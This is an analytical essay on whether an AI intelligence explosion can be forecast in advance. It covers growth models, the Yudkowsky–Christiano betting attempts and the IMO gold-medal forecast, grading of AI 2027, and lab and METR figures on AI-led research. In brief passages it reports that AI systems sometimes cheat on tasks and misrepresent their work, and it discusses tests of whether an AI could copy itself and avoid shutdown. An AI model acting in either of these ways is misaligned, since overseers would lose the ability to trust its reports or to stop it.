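Someone who bets on an explosion may have to wait far longer than 19 months. The examples so far from Li and colleagues assume that r is known to be 1.39. If r is only slightly above 1, the blow-up still comes, but much later. In the smooth version of their model, it takes about 17 months when r is 1.39, more than five years when r is 1.1, and over fifty years when r is 1.01.

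Li and colleagues illustrate the effect with a distribution for r that matches Ho and Whitfill's interval for computer vision. In this distribution, r has a 74% chance of being above 1. When r is above 1, the median wait is 17 months, but the wait exceeds five years in 15% of cases and ten years in 7.4%. The average wait is infinite because values of r very close to 1 produce such long delays.

A forecaster who accepts these numbers should see a 37% chance of five years passing without a blow-up. That combines a 26% chance that r is at or below 1 and no blow-up ever comes with an 11% chance that r is above 1 but the wait exceeds five years. After five years without a blow-up, the forecaster's confidence that r is above 1 should fall from 74% to about 30%. The forecast is testable, but the test takes years and may still leave a reasonable person undecided. Anyone who took up Cowen's challenge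 to bet on a market crash would also have to keep paying to hold the position open during the wait.

### How delays change the warning

Ord's paper focuses on what Ord calls the generation time, which is the time one round of the feedback loop takes, from one AI system to the improved system that takes over the research. If the first round takes six months and each later round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into a year. But if every round takes at least some minimum time, even a single day, only finitely many rounds can happen before any given date, so a blow-up is impossible however much each round achieves.

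Ord thinks it very unlikely that the generation time can get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but that improves only a small part of the system. Improving the main training process takes months, and developing a new generation of chip-making machinery can take decades.

Progress can be fast even if there is a minimum generation time. Growth could speed up for a while, settle at a very fast exponential rate, and level off only when AI reached some other limit. Even a tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of progress each year.

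Li and colleagues analyze the case where every improvement takes a fixed time to start contributing to research. With a three-month delay, A never becomes infinite, but in the long run its logarithm doubles about every 6.4 months. Since there is no blow-up date, the warning time has to end at a chosen level of capability. In a rough numerical solution of their equation, A reaches a thousand times its starting value after about 33 months, compared with about 15.5 without the delay. The next thousandfold gain takes about 11 months instead of one.

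People would have far more time to respond, but the acceleration would be harder to spot. In the same solution, the first four doublings take about 5.7, 5.2, 4.3 and 3.7 months. Each is roughly 10% to 15% shorter than the one before, compared with 24% without a delay.

Ord also doubts that growth figures alone could show whether a blow-up is coming. Suppose that AI capability grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. The growth rate could keep rising in this way forever without a blow-up, although the figures look like the start of one. Unless researchers already know the shape of the curve, measurements from a limited period can neither confirm a coming blow-up nor rule it out. Ord suggests that governments require AI companies to report their generation times, which would at least show whether those times are getting shorter.

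### What the models cannot forecast

None of these models gives a calendar date for an explosion. Chan and colleagues count their 17 months from the point when AI has fully automated AI research, and their equation cannot predict when that will happen. Li and colleagues describe their figures as illustrations, not forecasts. In the smooth version of their model, the blow-up comes after 16.65 months if the 4.5-month doubling time describes the initial growth rate, and after 19 months if the first doubling actually takes 4.5 months. The difference is longer than the 1.67 months of warning that their observer gets.

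Such dates have been taken too literally before. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to two thousand years of world population data, and the curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Li and colleagues noted a month before that date that the population was still finite.

The models also don't connect any value of A to something people would notice or fear, such as an AI that can run a company or overthrow a government. Most of the models treat better software as equivalent to more researchers, but Ho and Whitfill remark that infinite copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would arguably have little effect on the world.

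An explosion might not show up in the economy either. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities AI needs to improve algorithms from the broad abilities that raise economic output. The narrow abilities could accelerate on their own, because a computer can quickly check whether a new algorithm is faster, while much other work has no such test. Someone who bet on a surge in economic growth could lose the bet even though AI research was accelerating as they predicted.

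## The search for an early bet between Yudkowsky and Christiano

In September 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about take-off speed for several days on the chat service Discord. Yudkowsky kept saying that reality surprises people who reason as Christiano does, and his main example was AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a champion Go player in 2016. Christiano replied that if this were true, Yudkowsky should be able to name in advance something that would surprise Christiano, and he offered to bet on any topic Yudkowsky liked. The two looked for such a bet with help from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI timelines, and the three released the transcripts that autumn.

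Yudkowsky and Christiano agreed that an AI able to improve itself to superintelligence in two years without human help would come before one able to do it in two hours. They disagreed about how long before. Christiano expected a gap of many years, because he thought the time required would fall smoothly, perhaps by half each year. At that rate it would take about thirteen years to fall from two years to two hours. Yudkowsky doubted that the gap would clearly be even two years. But nobody could measure this time for the systems of 2021, so they needed something else to bet on.

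Yudkowsky was confident enough about timing to have bet the economist Bryan Caplan that the world would end by 2030, so Cotra thought he must also disagree with Christiano about some earlier event. Yudkowsky answered that he didn't know much about the period before the end.

### The candidates that failed

The obvious candidate for a bet was Christiano's prediction that world output would double in four years before it doubled in one. Christiano disliked it because Yudkowsky could win only at the very end. Yudkowsky remarked that bets can no longer be settled then. In 2022, in the discussion under *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, they returned to the idea, and Christiano offered to put 25% on four consecutive years of growth above 10% before 2045. Yudkowsky would win early if the end looked too close for four such years to happen first, for instance if output grew 50% in one year after growing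 less than 10% the year before. Christiano admitted that it was unsatisfying to pay out right before the end on rather arbitrary conditions.

Cotra suggested betting on AI benchmarks, which settle much sooner. Yudkowsky could bet that scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, would rise faster than Christiano expected. But Yudkowsky said that if a benchmark already had two years of trend behind it, he too would probably expect the trend to continue. He thought some trends would break upward, but he didn't know which ones, and he admitted that he couldn't have picked Go in 2015. He wanted to bet on a portfolio of trends.

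A portfolio of bets on different trends would have been a good test. Suppose there are twenty independent trends, and Christiano gives each a 10% chance of breaking upward while Yudkowsky gives each 20%. Five breaks would be about 5.5 times as likely on Yudkowsky's numbers as on Christiano's, while two breaks would be about twice as likely on Christiano's. Christiano was willing to bet if somebody could define a break, but nobody did. Yudkowsky also feared that they would both look up the same past data and make the same forecast, each believing that the data fitted his own theory.

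Yudkowsky may have passed up a bet on the MATH benchmark that he would have won. Alexander Wei of OpenAI, whose July 2025 announcement appears in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, forecast in 2021 that AI would score 30% on MATH by July 2025, and thought everyone else was too optimistic. Within a year, scores were far ahead of forecasters' expectations. However, Christiano never gave a number for MATH, so Yudkowsky had no forecast of his to bet against.

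Yudkowsky did make one near-term prediction, that AI would pass through the human range faster in each new field, as he thought it had in Go compared with chess. Christiano asked him to choose a field, and suggested betting on how long AI would take to go from "median high schooler" to Olympiad medallist in mathematics. But Christiano also expected such climbs to take years instead of decades, so they mostly agreed. They had trouble measuring the climb in other fields, such as programming, which has no equivalent of a chess rating. Christiano proposed using wages, but this worked badly for Go, because even the best players earn about as much as a low-paid engineer.

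They also discussed several events that could be evidence for Christiano's view but whose absence wouldn't support Yudkowsky's. If a company like Tesla were getting ready to build a factory that could copy itself, including the mining and chipmaking, Yudkowsky would conclude that Christiano was right. Christiano expected such factories only after output had started doubling every four years, so their absence before then wouldn't count against him. Yudkowsky also said that AI projects costing more than $50 billion would favour Christiano a little, and that projects costing $10 trillion would favour him by a factor of perhaps twenty. In a second transcript, from Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, he added that $20 million salaries for ordinary good programmers would also count heavily for Christiano. But Christiano's view didn't require such spending or salaries to come soon.

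A demanding Turing test, in which capable judges try hard to tell an AI from a person, did not work as a bet because a pass in the next few years would have surprised both men. Yudkowsky thought no AI would pass before the end of the world. Christiano thought none would pass before the first four-year doubling of world output, which Yudkowsky did not expect to happen before the end.

They also looked for a bet in financial markets. Yudkowsky suggested that if Christiano believed in a smooth future, he should sell cheap insurance against sudden falls in share prices. Cotra objected that Christiano's view gave him no reason to price such insurance below the market. Christiano said he would probably sell options on sharp rises at better than market odds, but he thought option prices were a terrible way to measure the disagreement. He already owned shares in AI companies, which he considered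 the natural way to bet on gradual growth.

The most promising subject for a bet was the size of individual breakthroughs. Christiano said he would be surprised if a clever new idea in a crowded field helped more than spending four times as much on computing. Yudkowsky expected bigger jumps to continue. Christiano said it would count significantly against his view if DeepMind beat Google Brain at machine translation by a factor of ten in computing power within the next year.

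This would have been an early bet that either man could win, but they couldn't agree on how to judge it. Companies seldom pay to rerun an expensive old model for a fair comparison, and the prediction depended on how many people were already working on translation, which neither of them knew. Past results didn't fit Christiano's view very well. He read the gains in the paper that introduced the transformer as roughly a hundredfold on English to German and tenfold on English to French. He counted this as evidence against his view but kept the prediction.

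Later that autumn, Yudkowsky thought he had found a breakthrough that had already happened. In another transcript, he and Christiano discuss EfficientZero, a program that reportedly learned Atari games from only 100,000 frames of play. Yudkowsky wrote that the result, if true, would "straight-up" falsify Christiano's view of modern AI. In the same message, he said he was having trouble finding out how many frames MuZero, an earlier program, would have needed.

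Yudkowsky's other idea was an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. He thought such a proof could easily come before any economic boom. According to Christiano and colleagues, Christiano gave it a one in three chance of coming before world economic growth reached a sustained 7% a year. Yudkowsky put the chance of a proof before the end of the world at 40% if the end came within about five years, and 65% if it came later. They didn't turn this into a bet, partly because Christiano said a proof wouldn't surprise him much.

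A proof found with AI settled the hypothesis in November 2026, while world output was still growing at about 3% a year. Yudkowsky would have won, but the outcome was at most about twice as likely by his numbers as by Christiano's. He can't have given more than 65% to a proof before the boom, since that was his highest figure for a proof at any time before the end.

### The Olympiad forecast

The only disagreement on which both men publicly committed themselves was also about mathematics. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for school students, with three problems on each of two days, each worth seven points. In November 2021 Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that AI would be capable of winning a gold medal by the end of 2025. Christiano at first ruled out 2025, but raised his estimate to 8% after looking at past problems and medal cut-offs. In February 2022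 Christiano published both forecasts, along with a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any of the contests from 2022 to 2025.

Christiano gave gold the higher figure because an AI might get lucky. In some years four complete solutions are enough for a gold, and some types of problem, such as geometry and inequalities, suit machines unusually well. He thought a fairly traditional theorem-proving program that could solve those and the two easiest problems would win gold in 10% to 20% of years. He was much more confident that a language model couldn't solve the hard combinatorics problems, which each need a new idea.

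Before the 2025 contest, he set out when he would concede. His terms appear on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a page where people bet play money on the outcome. The developers had to finish the AI before 15 July 2025 and leave it unchanged after seeing the problems. The AI had the students' time limit of four and a half hours a day and had to submit a single proof for each problem, in ordinary or formal language. A partly correct proof earned no credit. The company could grade the answers itself if its grading looked defensible.

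The deadline remained ambiguous, because Yudkowsky had spoken of the capability existing by the end of 2025 and Christiano of an AI built before the contest. Christiano said he would have given about 10% to a version that let companies attempt the 2025 problems until December. Compared with Yudkowsky's 16%, that estimate would have made a gold medal about a third weaker as evidence, measured in bits.

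Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, recorded OpenAI's announcement on 19 July that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems under the students' time limits, without tools or internet access. Three former medallists graded each proof and gave the model 35 points out of 42, exactly enough for gold. Google DeepMind then announced that a version of its Gemini model had solved the same five problems, and the Olympiad's own graders confirmed its score.

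The price on Manifold was below 50% shortly before the contest. It rose to 93% after OpenAI's announcement, and the market resolved to yes once Christiano confirmed the result. His 4% forecast about the hardest problem did better, since the 2025 models failed on the kind of problem he had expected them to.

On Manifold, Christiano had already explained part of his error. He thought he had overestimated the difficulty of tasks in his own field, as experts often do, and had kept his estimate low partly to stay consistent with his first reaction. But he also said that public progress in AI mathematics had been close to the 90th percentile of what he expected, so the main cause of his error was the progress itself. Yudkowsky won a bet on an outcome he had called unlikely. He had put its probability at 16% or more and never raised that minimum, although Christiano invited him to before the result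 could be known.

### How much the gold should change anyone's mind

Christiano had written that Yudkowsky would earn "1 bit of epistemic credit" if he won. A bit is one doubling of the odds. Yudkowsky gave the outcome 16% and Christiano gave it 8%, so the likelihood ratio is 16/8 = 2. If Yudkowsky won, someone who had trusted the two men equally, at odds of 1 to 1, should move to 2 to 1 in his favour, a probability of two in three.

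If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 92/84, or about 1.1, in Christiano's favour. That is an eighth of a bit, enough to move someone evenly split between the two views from 50% to about 52% for Christiano's. Both men expected no gold, so that result would have been weak evidence between them. If Yudkowsky had named a higher figure, such as 50%, he would have gained much more from a win, over two and a half bits, but he would also have lost much more if no AI had succeeded.

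An observer who starts from an even split would need odds of 99 to 1 to become 99% sure of Yudkowsky's view, which would take nearly seven one-bit wins in a row. Christiano wrote that such updates are slow and that he would have preferred a bigger portfolio of bets.

Even one bit may be an overestimate. A reader of Christiano's post argued that the weight given to Yudkowsky should rise by more like 5% than 100%, since neither man had spent much time on the question, and Christiano largely agreed. The ratio of 2 compares two forecasts made after a few hours' thought at most, while people want to know which man's theory about AI is better. Christiano was also uneasy that many deep learning researchers probably sided with Yudkowsky, or would have gone above 16%, which would make Yudkowsky's win weak evidence for foom.

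Christiano had also written down how a gold medal would change his beliefs. It would raise his probability of transformative AI (AI powerful enough to remake the economy) by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a fast take-off from 30% to perhaps 50%. These changes would multiply the odds by 2 and 2.3 respectively.

These numbers also imply that he should have put a fast take-off at about 28% if no gold had come. He gave a gold only an 8% chance, so his overall 30% had to be the average of 50% with weight 0.08 and 28% with weight 0.92. He was prepared to raise his estimate by twenty points after a gold and lower it by less than two without one, which is reasonable for an event he thought so unlikely. He would therefore have learned almost nothing about take-off speed from years of failed attempts at the Olympiad.

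Christiano reasoned that an unexpected gold in a mathematics contest would be relevant to take-off because it would suggest that AI progress depends more on where people direct their effort and engineering, and less on slow, smooth improvement as models grow. If so, a sudden push on some important ability could also produce a sudden jump.

Christiano listed good reasons not to read too much into an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Theorem proving had almost no trend to extrapolate, so a gold couldn't show that extrapolation fails. Few people had invested in it, and his claim was about smooth progress in crowded fields. Theorem proving was also worth little money, so it didn't test his prediction that companies would invest heavily in useful AI well before a take-off. He also thought that he and Yudkowsky were hopeful about similar methods for building a theorem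 prover.

The forecast mainly tested how soon one ability would arrive. Someone who expected steady, rapid progress in AI, with growth rising to 10% and then 20% a year on the way to superintelligence, could have given a gold in 2025 a 60% chance and still believed in a slow take-off. Someone else could have expected slow progress in mathematics until 2035, followed by a foom within a week. The gold should make the first person more confident about their timeline and the second less confident, but it gives neither much reason to change their mind about take-off speed.

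The 2025 problems also happened to be a poor test. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than any AI had solved. This was close to the lucky gold that Christiano had worried about, except that general language models won it instead of a traditional theorem prover. Readers of *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* disagreed about how surprised to be. One wrote that the medal had obviously been coming, and another answered that the prediction market had stood at about 40% just before. I side with the second reader, at least about the date, because people had been free to bet on it and the odds were still against it.

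### A systematic search for better questions

Yudkowsky and Christiano improvised their search for a bet in a chat. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how people make predictions, searched more systematically in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). The researchers looked for questions that would be answered soon and whose answers would bring two opposed groups closer together. The groups disagreed about the risk of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster, rather than about take-off speed.

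A 2023 study had 22 participants, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical. The worried participants were experts on AI and its risks. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. The median worried participant put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.12%.

The participants read background material, debated each other and proposed questions that would resolve by 2030. For each question, they estimated how likely a "yes" was and what they would think about the risk after a "yes" and after a "no". The researchers could then calculate how much each question was expected to narrow the gap.

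One of the best questions was whether METR, or a similar group, would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics were unconvinced by the theoretical arguments for AI risk, but said that a real demonstration of dangerous abilities would shift their views. But the participants' answers implied that learning the result would close only about 5% of the gap between the groups, or one percentage point out of twenty. Weeks of discussion didn't bring them much closer either.

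Part of the difficulty is that the same evidence can move two groups further apart even when they agree on how strong it is. Suppose both groups see a warning sign that they consider ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. The sceptics' probability of catastrophe should rise from 0.12% to about 1.2%, and the worried group's from 20% to about 71%, which widens the gap between them from about 20 percentage points to about 70. The groups would come closer if the sceptics found the sign much stronger evidence than the worried group did, or if its absence reassured the worried group.

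The researchers found little sign that either group had failed to engage with the other's arguments, or that different expectations for the next few years explained most of their disagreement. Different long-term expectations and deeper differences of worldview seemed more important. When the researchers asked about a broader set of severe harms from AI over the next thousand years, the medians were much closer, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the worried group. If people mostly agree about the years before 2030 and disagree about what happens later, no choice of question can produce a decisive early bet.

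The institute had also collected forecasts about the Olympiad in a separate 2022 tournament. When it scored the early results in 2025, it reported that superforecasters had on average given AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold by 2025, and AI experts 8.6%. Christiano's 8% was therefore close to the experts' average. The experts, who were also more worried about extinction, had given the outcome about 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters had, a difference of nearly two bits in the experts' favour. But across all the resolved questions, the institute found no clear relationship between forecasters' short-run accuracy and how much long-term risk they saw.

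## AI 2027 and the figures AI companies report

Yudkowsky told Cotra that he didn't know much about the period before the end. In April 2025 Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario that describes that period as a series of dated events. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, which builds AI mainly to speed up its own AI research. In 2027 AI takes over all of the company's programming, and superintelligence follows by the end of the year.

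That take-off lasts less than a year, so the story is about a fast take-off or something very close to one. Unlike the foom argument, it commits to numbers for the years beforehand. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), in which Kokotajlo's group marks its own work, compares the claims for 2025 with what happened:

| Claim for 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| By the middle of the year, AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults | 74.5%, from a starting point of 72% |
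| The leading company earns $18 billion a year | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
| The leading company is worth $500 billion in June | OpenAI was worth that in October |
| The leader is 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | The top American companies were 0 to 2 months apart |
| AI agents are impressive in theory but unreliable in practice | Broadly correct |

AI 2027 describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose software research is 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026 as it would be without AI. In the forecasting model behind the story, AI can by then complete programming tasks that take a person about three working weeks, with an 80% success rate. The leading company in the story earns $55 billion a year and is worth $2.5 trillion. These financial claims are the easiest to check, but they are weak evidence about take-off speed, because AI companies would also get rich before a slow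 take-off.

### How the group graded its own scenario

For each numerical claim, the group worked out how fast the world was moving compared with the story. A score of 1 means events are on schedule, and 0.5 means they are moving half as fast. The overall score was about 0.65.

At that pace, everything takes about one and a half times as long. The story's take-off, which runs from about 21 to 33 months after publication, would instead run from about 32 to 51 months after, or from late 2027 to mid-2029. The group also expects computing power and staff numbers to grow more slowly in future, so it puts the take-off between mid-2028 and mid-2030, a two-year span that would no longer count as fast.

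The score depends uncomfortably heavily on how the group averaged the claims. Seven of the fifteen concern computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. If every claim counts equally, the mean is 0.75 and the median 0.84. With 0.84, the same arithmetic puts the end of the take-off in the summer of 2028, a year earlier. The group had a decent reason for giving computing power less weight, since it is mainly uncertain about how capable AI becomes with a given amount of computing power.

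The claim about programming tasks has a bigger problem, which is that the progress it predicts depends on the model used. In 2025, progress on this measure ran at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the original model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the curve first published, because that graph contained an error. If the story is on schedule, AI can complete tasks of three weeks by the end of 2026 in the original model, and tasks of about a year in the group's newer model. Both models can produce the same take-off in 2027, even though the task lengths they give for the end of 2026 differ by a factor of about 17. If AI could handle ten-week tasks by then, progress would be ahead of the story's schedule under the original model and well behind it under the newer one.

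The answer may not be measurable. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's finding that the model Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, which was near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the abilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

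One reader of the grading thought some of the qualitative claims were too vague to grade. *AI 2027* says companies will update their models "frequently", which could mean every day or every few months. The reader also asked how the group could grade how far ahead the leading company was without naming it. Other claims were easy to get right, and the group admits that its description of how companies train their models was already true when the story came out.

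The claim about faster research scored badly, perhaps unfairly. The AI Futures Project explained in a reply that its estimate for early 2025 was too high because, when *AI 2027* appeared, METR had not yet published a trial in which open-source programmers took longer to finish tasks when they could use AI. It now thinks AI's contribution grew from a lower starting point and by late 2025 had reached about the level it originally estimated for the start of the year.

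The group's dates have moved as well. Early in 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of coding was 2029, with superintelligence about a year later. His co-author Eli Lifland expected coding automation in the early 2030s and a take-off of about two years. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* describes a revised outlook in which superintelligence arrives closer to 2034. But in a debate with Erdil in November 2026, Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027, as in the original story.

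Changing a forecast is sensible when the evidence changes, but anyone betting against "the AI 2027 view" would need to say which version they meant. The group also guessed that even at the end of 2026 it would be hard to be highly confident about whether a take-off would begin in 2027. AI 2027 has more dated steps than the foom argument, but they may still not show in time whether a take-off is coming.

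### What the companies' own figures measure

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on how much AI contributes to their research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude, the company's AI model, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February.

*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report from IT之家, describes how Anthropic measured AI's role in its work. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, internal messages and other documents for July. Claude investigated how people carried out these tasks, and a separate Claude judge rated AI's role in them from 0 (no AI) to 5 (full autonomy). At level 4, AI does most of the task from a general instruction and a person only supervises. About 26% of the work reached level 4, and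 none reached level 5. More than 90% reached at least the level the scale calls "collaboration".

The share of work that people hand over to AI is different from how much faster the research goes. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be larger, because AI also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller, because people have to check the results. The share also doesn't measure how important the handed-over work is.

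A rise from under 1% to 26% in six months could come from steady improvement rather than the start of an explosion, because level 4 is a threshold. If Claude went from just below level 4 to just above it on many tasks at once, the figure would jump even though Claude had improved only a little.

OpenAI measured 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in its research organisation by mid-August. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps. Popular AI (2026) points out in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* that an agent-workday is eight hours of running time. An agent that never stops completes three of these a day, so the figure amounts to about one agent per researcher running around the clock. Time spent on a useless experiment counts as much as time spent making a discovery. Li and colleagues note that OpenAI's computing power was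 also growing, which makes the trend harder to interpret.

In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI itself expects overall progress to rise more slowly than its measures of activity, because research has many other bottlenecks. The company also says it has met its goal of building an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks under direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

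OpenAI's follow-up in November reported less favorable results for the intern. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help, and failed 75% of complex programming tasks involving inference (running trained models). An agent can manage some tasks that take days and still fail at many that take hours. These failures matter a lot for a take-off because somebody has to notice and fix them.

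Anthropic has also reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal opinion, argues that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, this increase implies that coding agents have more than doubled a researcher's output. Others at METR disagree.

AI research needs computing power as well as researchers, so even an exact figure for researchers' productivity would not show how much faster AI improves. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would require about ten times the productivity gain it had observed, which would mean a fortyfold gain if the observed one is fourfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disagrees strongly, offering a guess that about fivefold would be enough. It also suggests that the AI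 Futures Project's model implies about eightfold.

Productivity figures from staff surveys deserve extra caution. METR (2026) found that surveys tend to show larger gains than field experiments. METR's review of Anthropic's February risk report concluded that the company's staff survey was weak evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size and how its questions were framed.

### An outside estimate of the pace

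Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's later attempt to estimate the pace of progress from inside Anthropic. METR's staff spent eleven weeks there, interviewed about fifteen employees, and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

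METR's estimate of 1.9 matches the claim in *AI 2027* for the end of 2026, but the two numbers measure different things. The *AI 2027* number covers only software research, while METR's covers everything that improves the models, including larger training runs. If half of the earlier progress came from growth in computing power, and that half continued at its old rate, the software half would have to triple for total progress to double. If METR is right, the story's most important claim about 2026 could well be on schedule, although the group had marked AI's contribution as behind schedule a year earlier.

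There are good reasons to doubt the estimate. Other reasonable analyses of the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the figure falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic's models are also approaching the maximum score on many of the benchmarks.

One doubling of the pace also does not show that an explosion has begun, because in an explosion the pace would have to keep rising. Epoch AI found that progress on its index accelerated by 90% in April 2024, around the time companies turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new way of training AI can therefore speed up progress once without starting a feedback loop.

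### What AI can discover by itself

Most of the company figures describe people and AI working together, but in an intelligence explosion, AI would have to find the improvements that people find now. Chan and colleagues cite some early successes. AI systems working by themselves found better solutions than human experts to an AI safety research problem. An automated system also came up with research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference, although workshops can have laxer standards than the main conference.

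OpenAI's GPT-6 cannot complete some research debugging tasks that experienced researchers finish in hours or days. Chan and colleagues add that AI systems sometimes cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work. This is a reason to be a little wary of Anthropic's 26%, since Claude did the rating.

METR found that AI at Anthropic could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life" that suggested it might soon.

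### Why insiders may know first

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain uses its best systems for its own research before the public sees them. Early in 2026, the reader who criticised the grading thought this prediction was turning out wrong, because the public seemed to be getting the best coding models only about a month after the companies had them.

The reader admitted that this was partly a guess, and outsiders have little to check it against. Anthropic had unreleased models in autumn 2026, and according to Lorica even METR had only limited access to them. The gap could also widen if a company decided its strongest models were too dangerous to release.

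Delaying a model's release hides more from outsiders when progress is faster. A three-month delay hides three months of progress at the normal pace, but thirty months' worth if progress is ten times as fast. Keeping a dangerous model inside the company may be the right decision, but it also removes one of the main ways everyone else learns how far AI has come.

Companies can also know more than their voluntary reports disclose. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares a report that Anthropic published in August with the private version that METR read. The public version described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold, so someone who read only that version could reasonably have guessed 1.3. The private version's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that a true figure above two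 was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

Readers also can't check the conclusion of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers.

Outside checks also take time. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, sixteen weeks after 15 July. In Li and colleagues' doubling example, an ideal observer who recognises an explosion has about seven weeks left.

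People inside the companies see the evidence months earlier, but they may disagree about it as much as Erdil and Kokotajlo do. METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were both very unsure what to conclude from it.

### Which readings would count for or against

Chan and colleagues want policymakers to consider making companies report standard indicators to governments and outside auditors. They suggest tracking the share of research contributions that AI produces and the pace of progress, such as improvements in the efficiency of algorithms, to detect the start of an explosion. They also want to know how far research is limited by computing power, data, slow processes and hard-to-automate tasks, to judge beforehand how likely an explosion is. Better estimates of r depend on knowing how companies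 divide their research spending between people and computing power for experiments and for AI researchers, so they ask for that too.

They don't set thresholds for any of these, but the growth models can help interpret them. The last row of this table adds the generation time, which Ord wants companies to report.

| Indicator | For a fast take-off | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of research contributions | Keeps rising, and comes to include choosing what to investigate | Stalls once AI has taken over the easier tasks |
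| Efficiency of algorithms | Doubles in less and less time | Doubles at a steady or slowing rate while AI does more of the work |
| Computing power for experiments | Small experiments are enough to find large improvements | Progress speeds up only when companies add more computers |
| Time between AI generations | Shrinks from months to weeks | Stays at several months |

The first two rows are most useful together. Suppose AI's share of the work at Anthropic rose from 26% to 80% during 2027. If progress sped up from twice the old rate to four times and then eight, with computing power growing as before, a fast take-off would look much more likely. If progress stayed at about twice the old rate, AI would have taken over most of the work without speeding up progress any further. That would be real evidence against a fast take-off, available before the event, which neither output figures nor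 the foom argument could provide.

At the end of 2026, AI's share has risen steeply and the pace has perhaps doubled once. This fits both the start of an explosion and the temporary growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues expect.

Flat figures would be hard to interpret if companies had slowed down on purpose. Anthropic expects its figures to change if AI developers agree to pace their work, as its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has urged. In that case, an observer would need to know how the companies were using their computing power. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check midway through METR's visit, before METR had reached a conclusion.

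## Interest rates as a test of what markets expect

People outside the AI companies can see market prices, which partly reflect the views of some investors who follow AI closely. In January 2023 Chow, Halperin and Mazlish proposed using long-term real interest rates to check AI timelines. They argued that these rates would be high if investors expected transformative AI soon. Rates were low, so either investors did not expect it or the market was making an enormous mistake.

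They use "transformative AI" to mean AI that leads to either of two extreme outcomes. Aligned AI, which acts as people intend, makes the world economy grow by 30% a year or more, while unaligned AI kills everyone. They expect that the prospect of either outcome would raise interest rates, whereas the prospect of extinction would lower share prices and the prospect of fast growth might raise them. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023), the academic version of the essay, adds that even fast growth could lower share prices, because higher interest rates make distant profits worth less today.

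### Why riches and extinction both raise rates

The argument uses a standard formula in economics, the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + σg

Here r is a real interest rate, not the returns to research effort as in the growth models, and g is growth. The term ρ measures how much people prefer money now to money later, partly because they might not live to spend it, and σ measures how strongly they want to even out their spending between rich years and poor ones.

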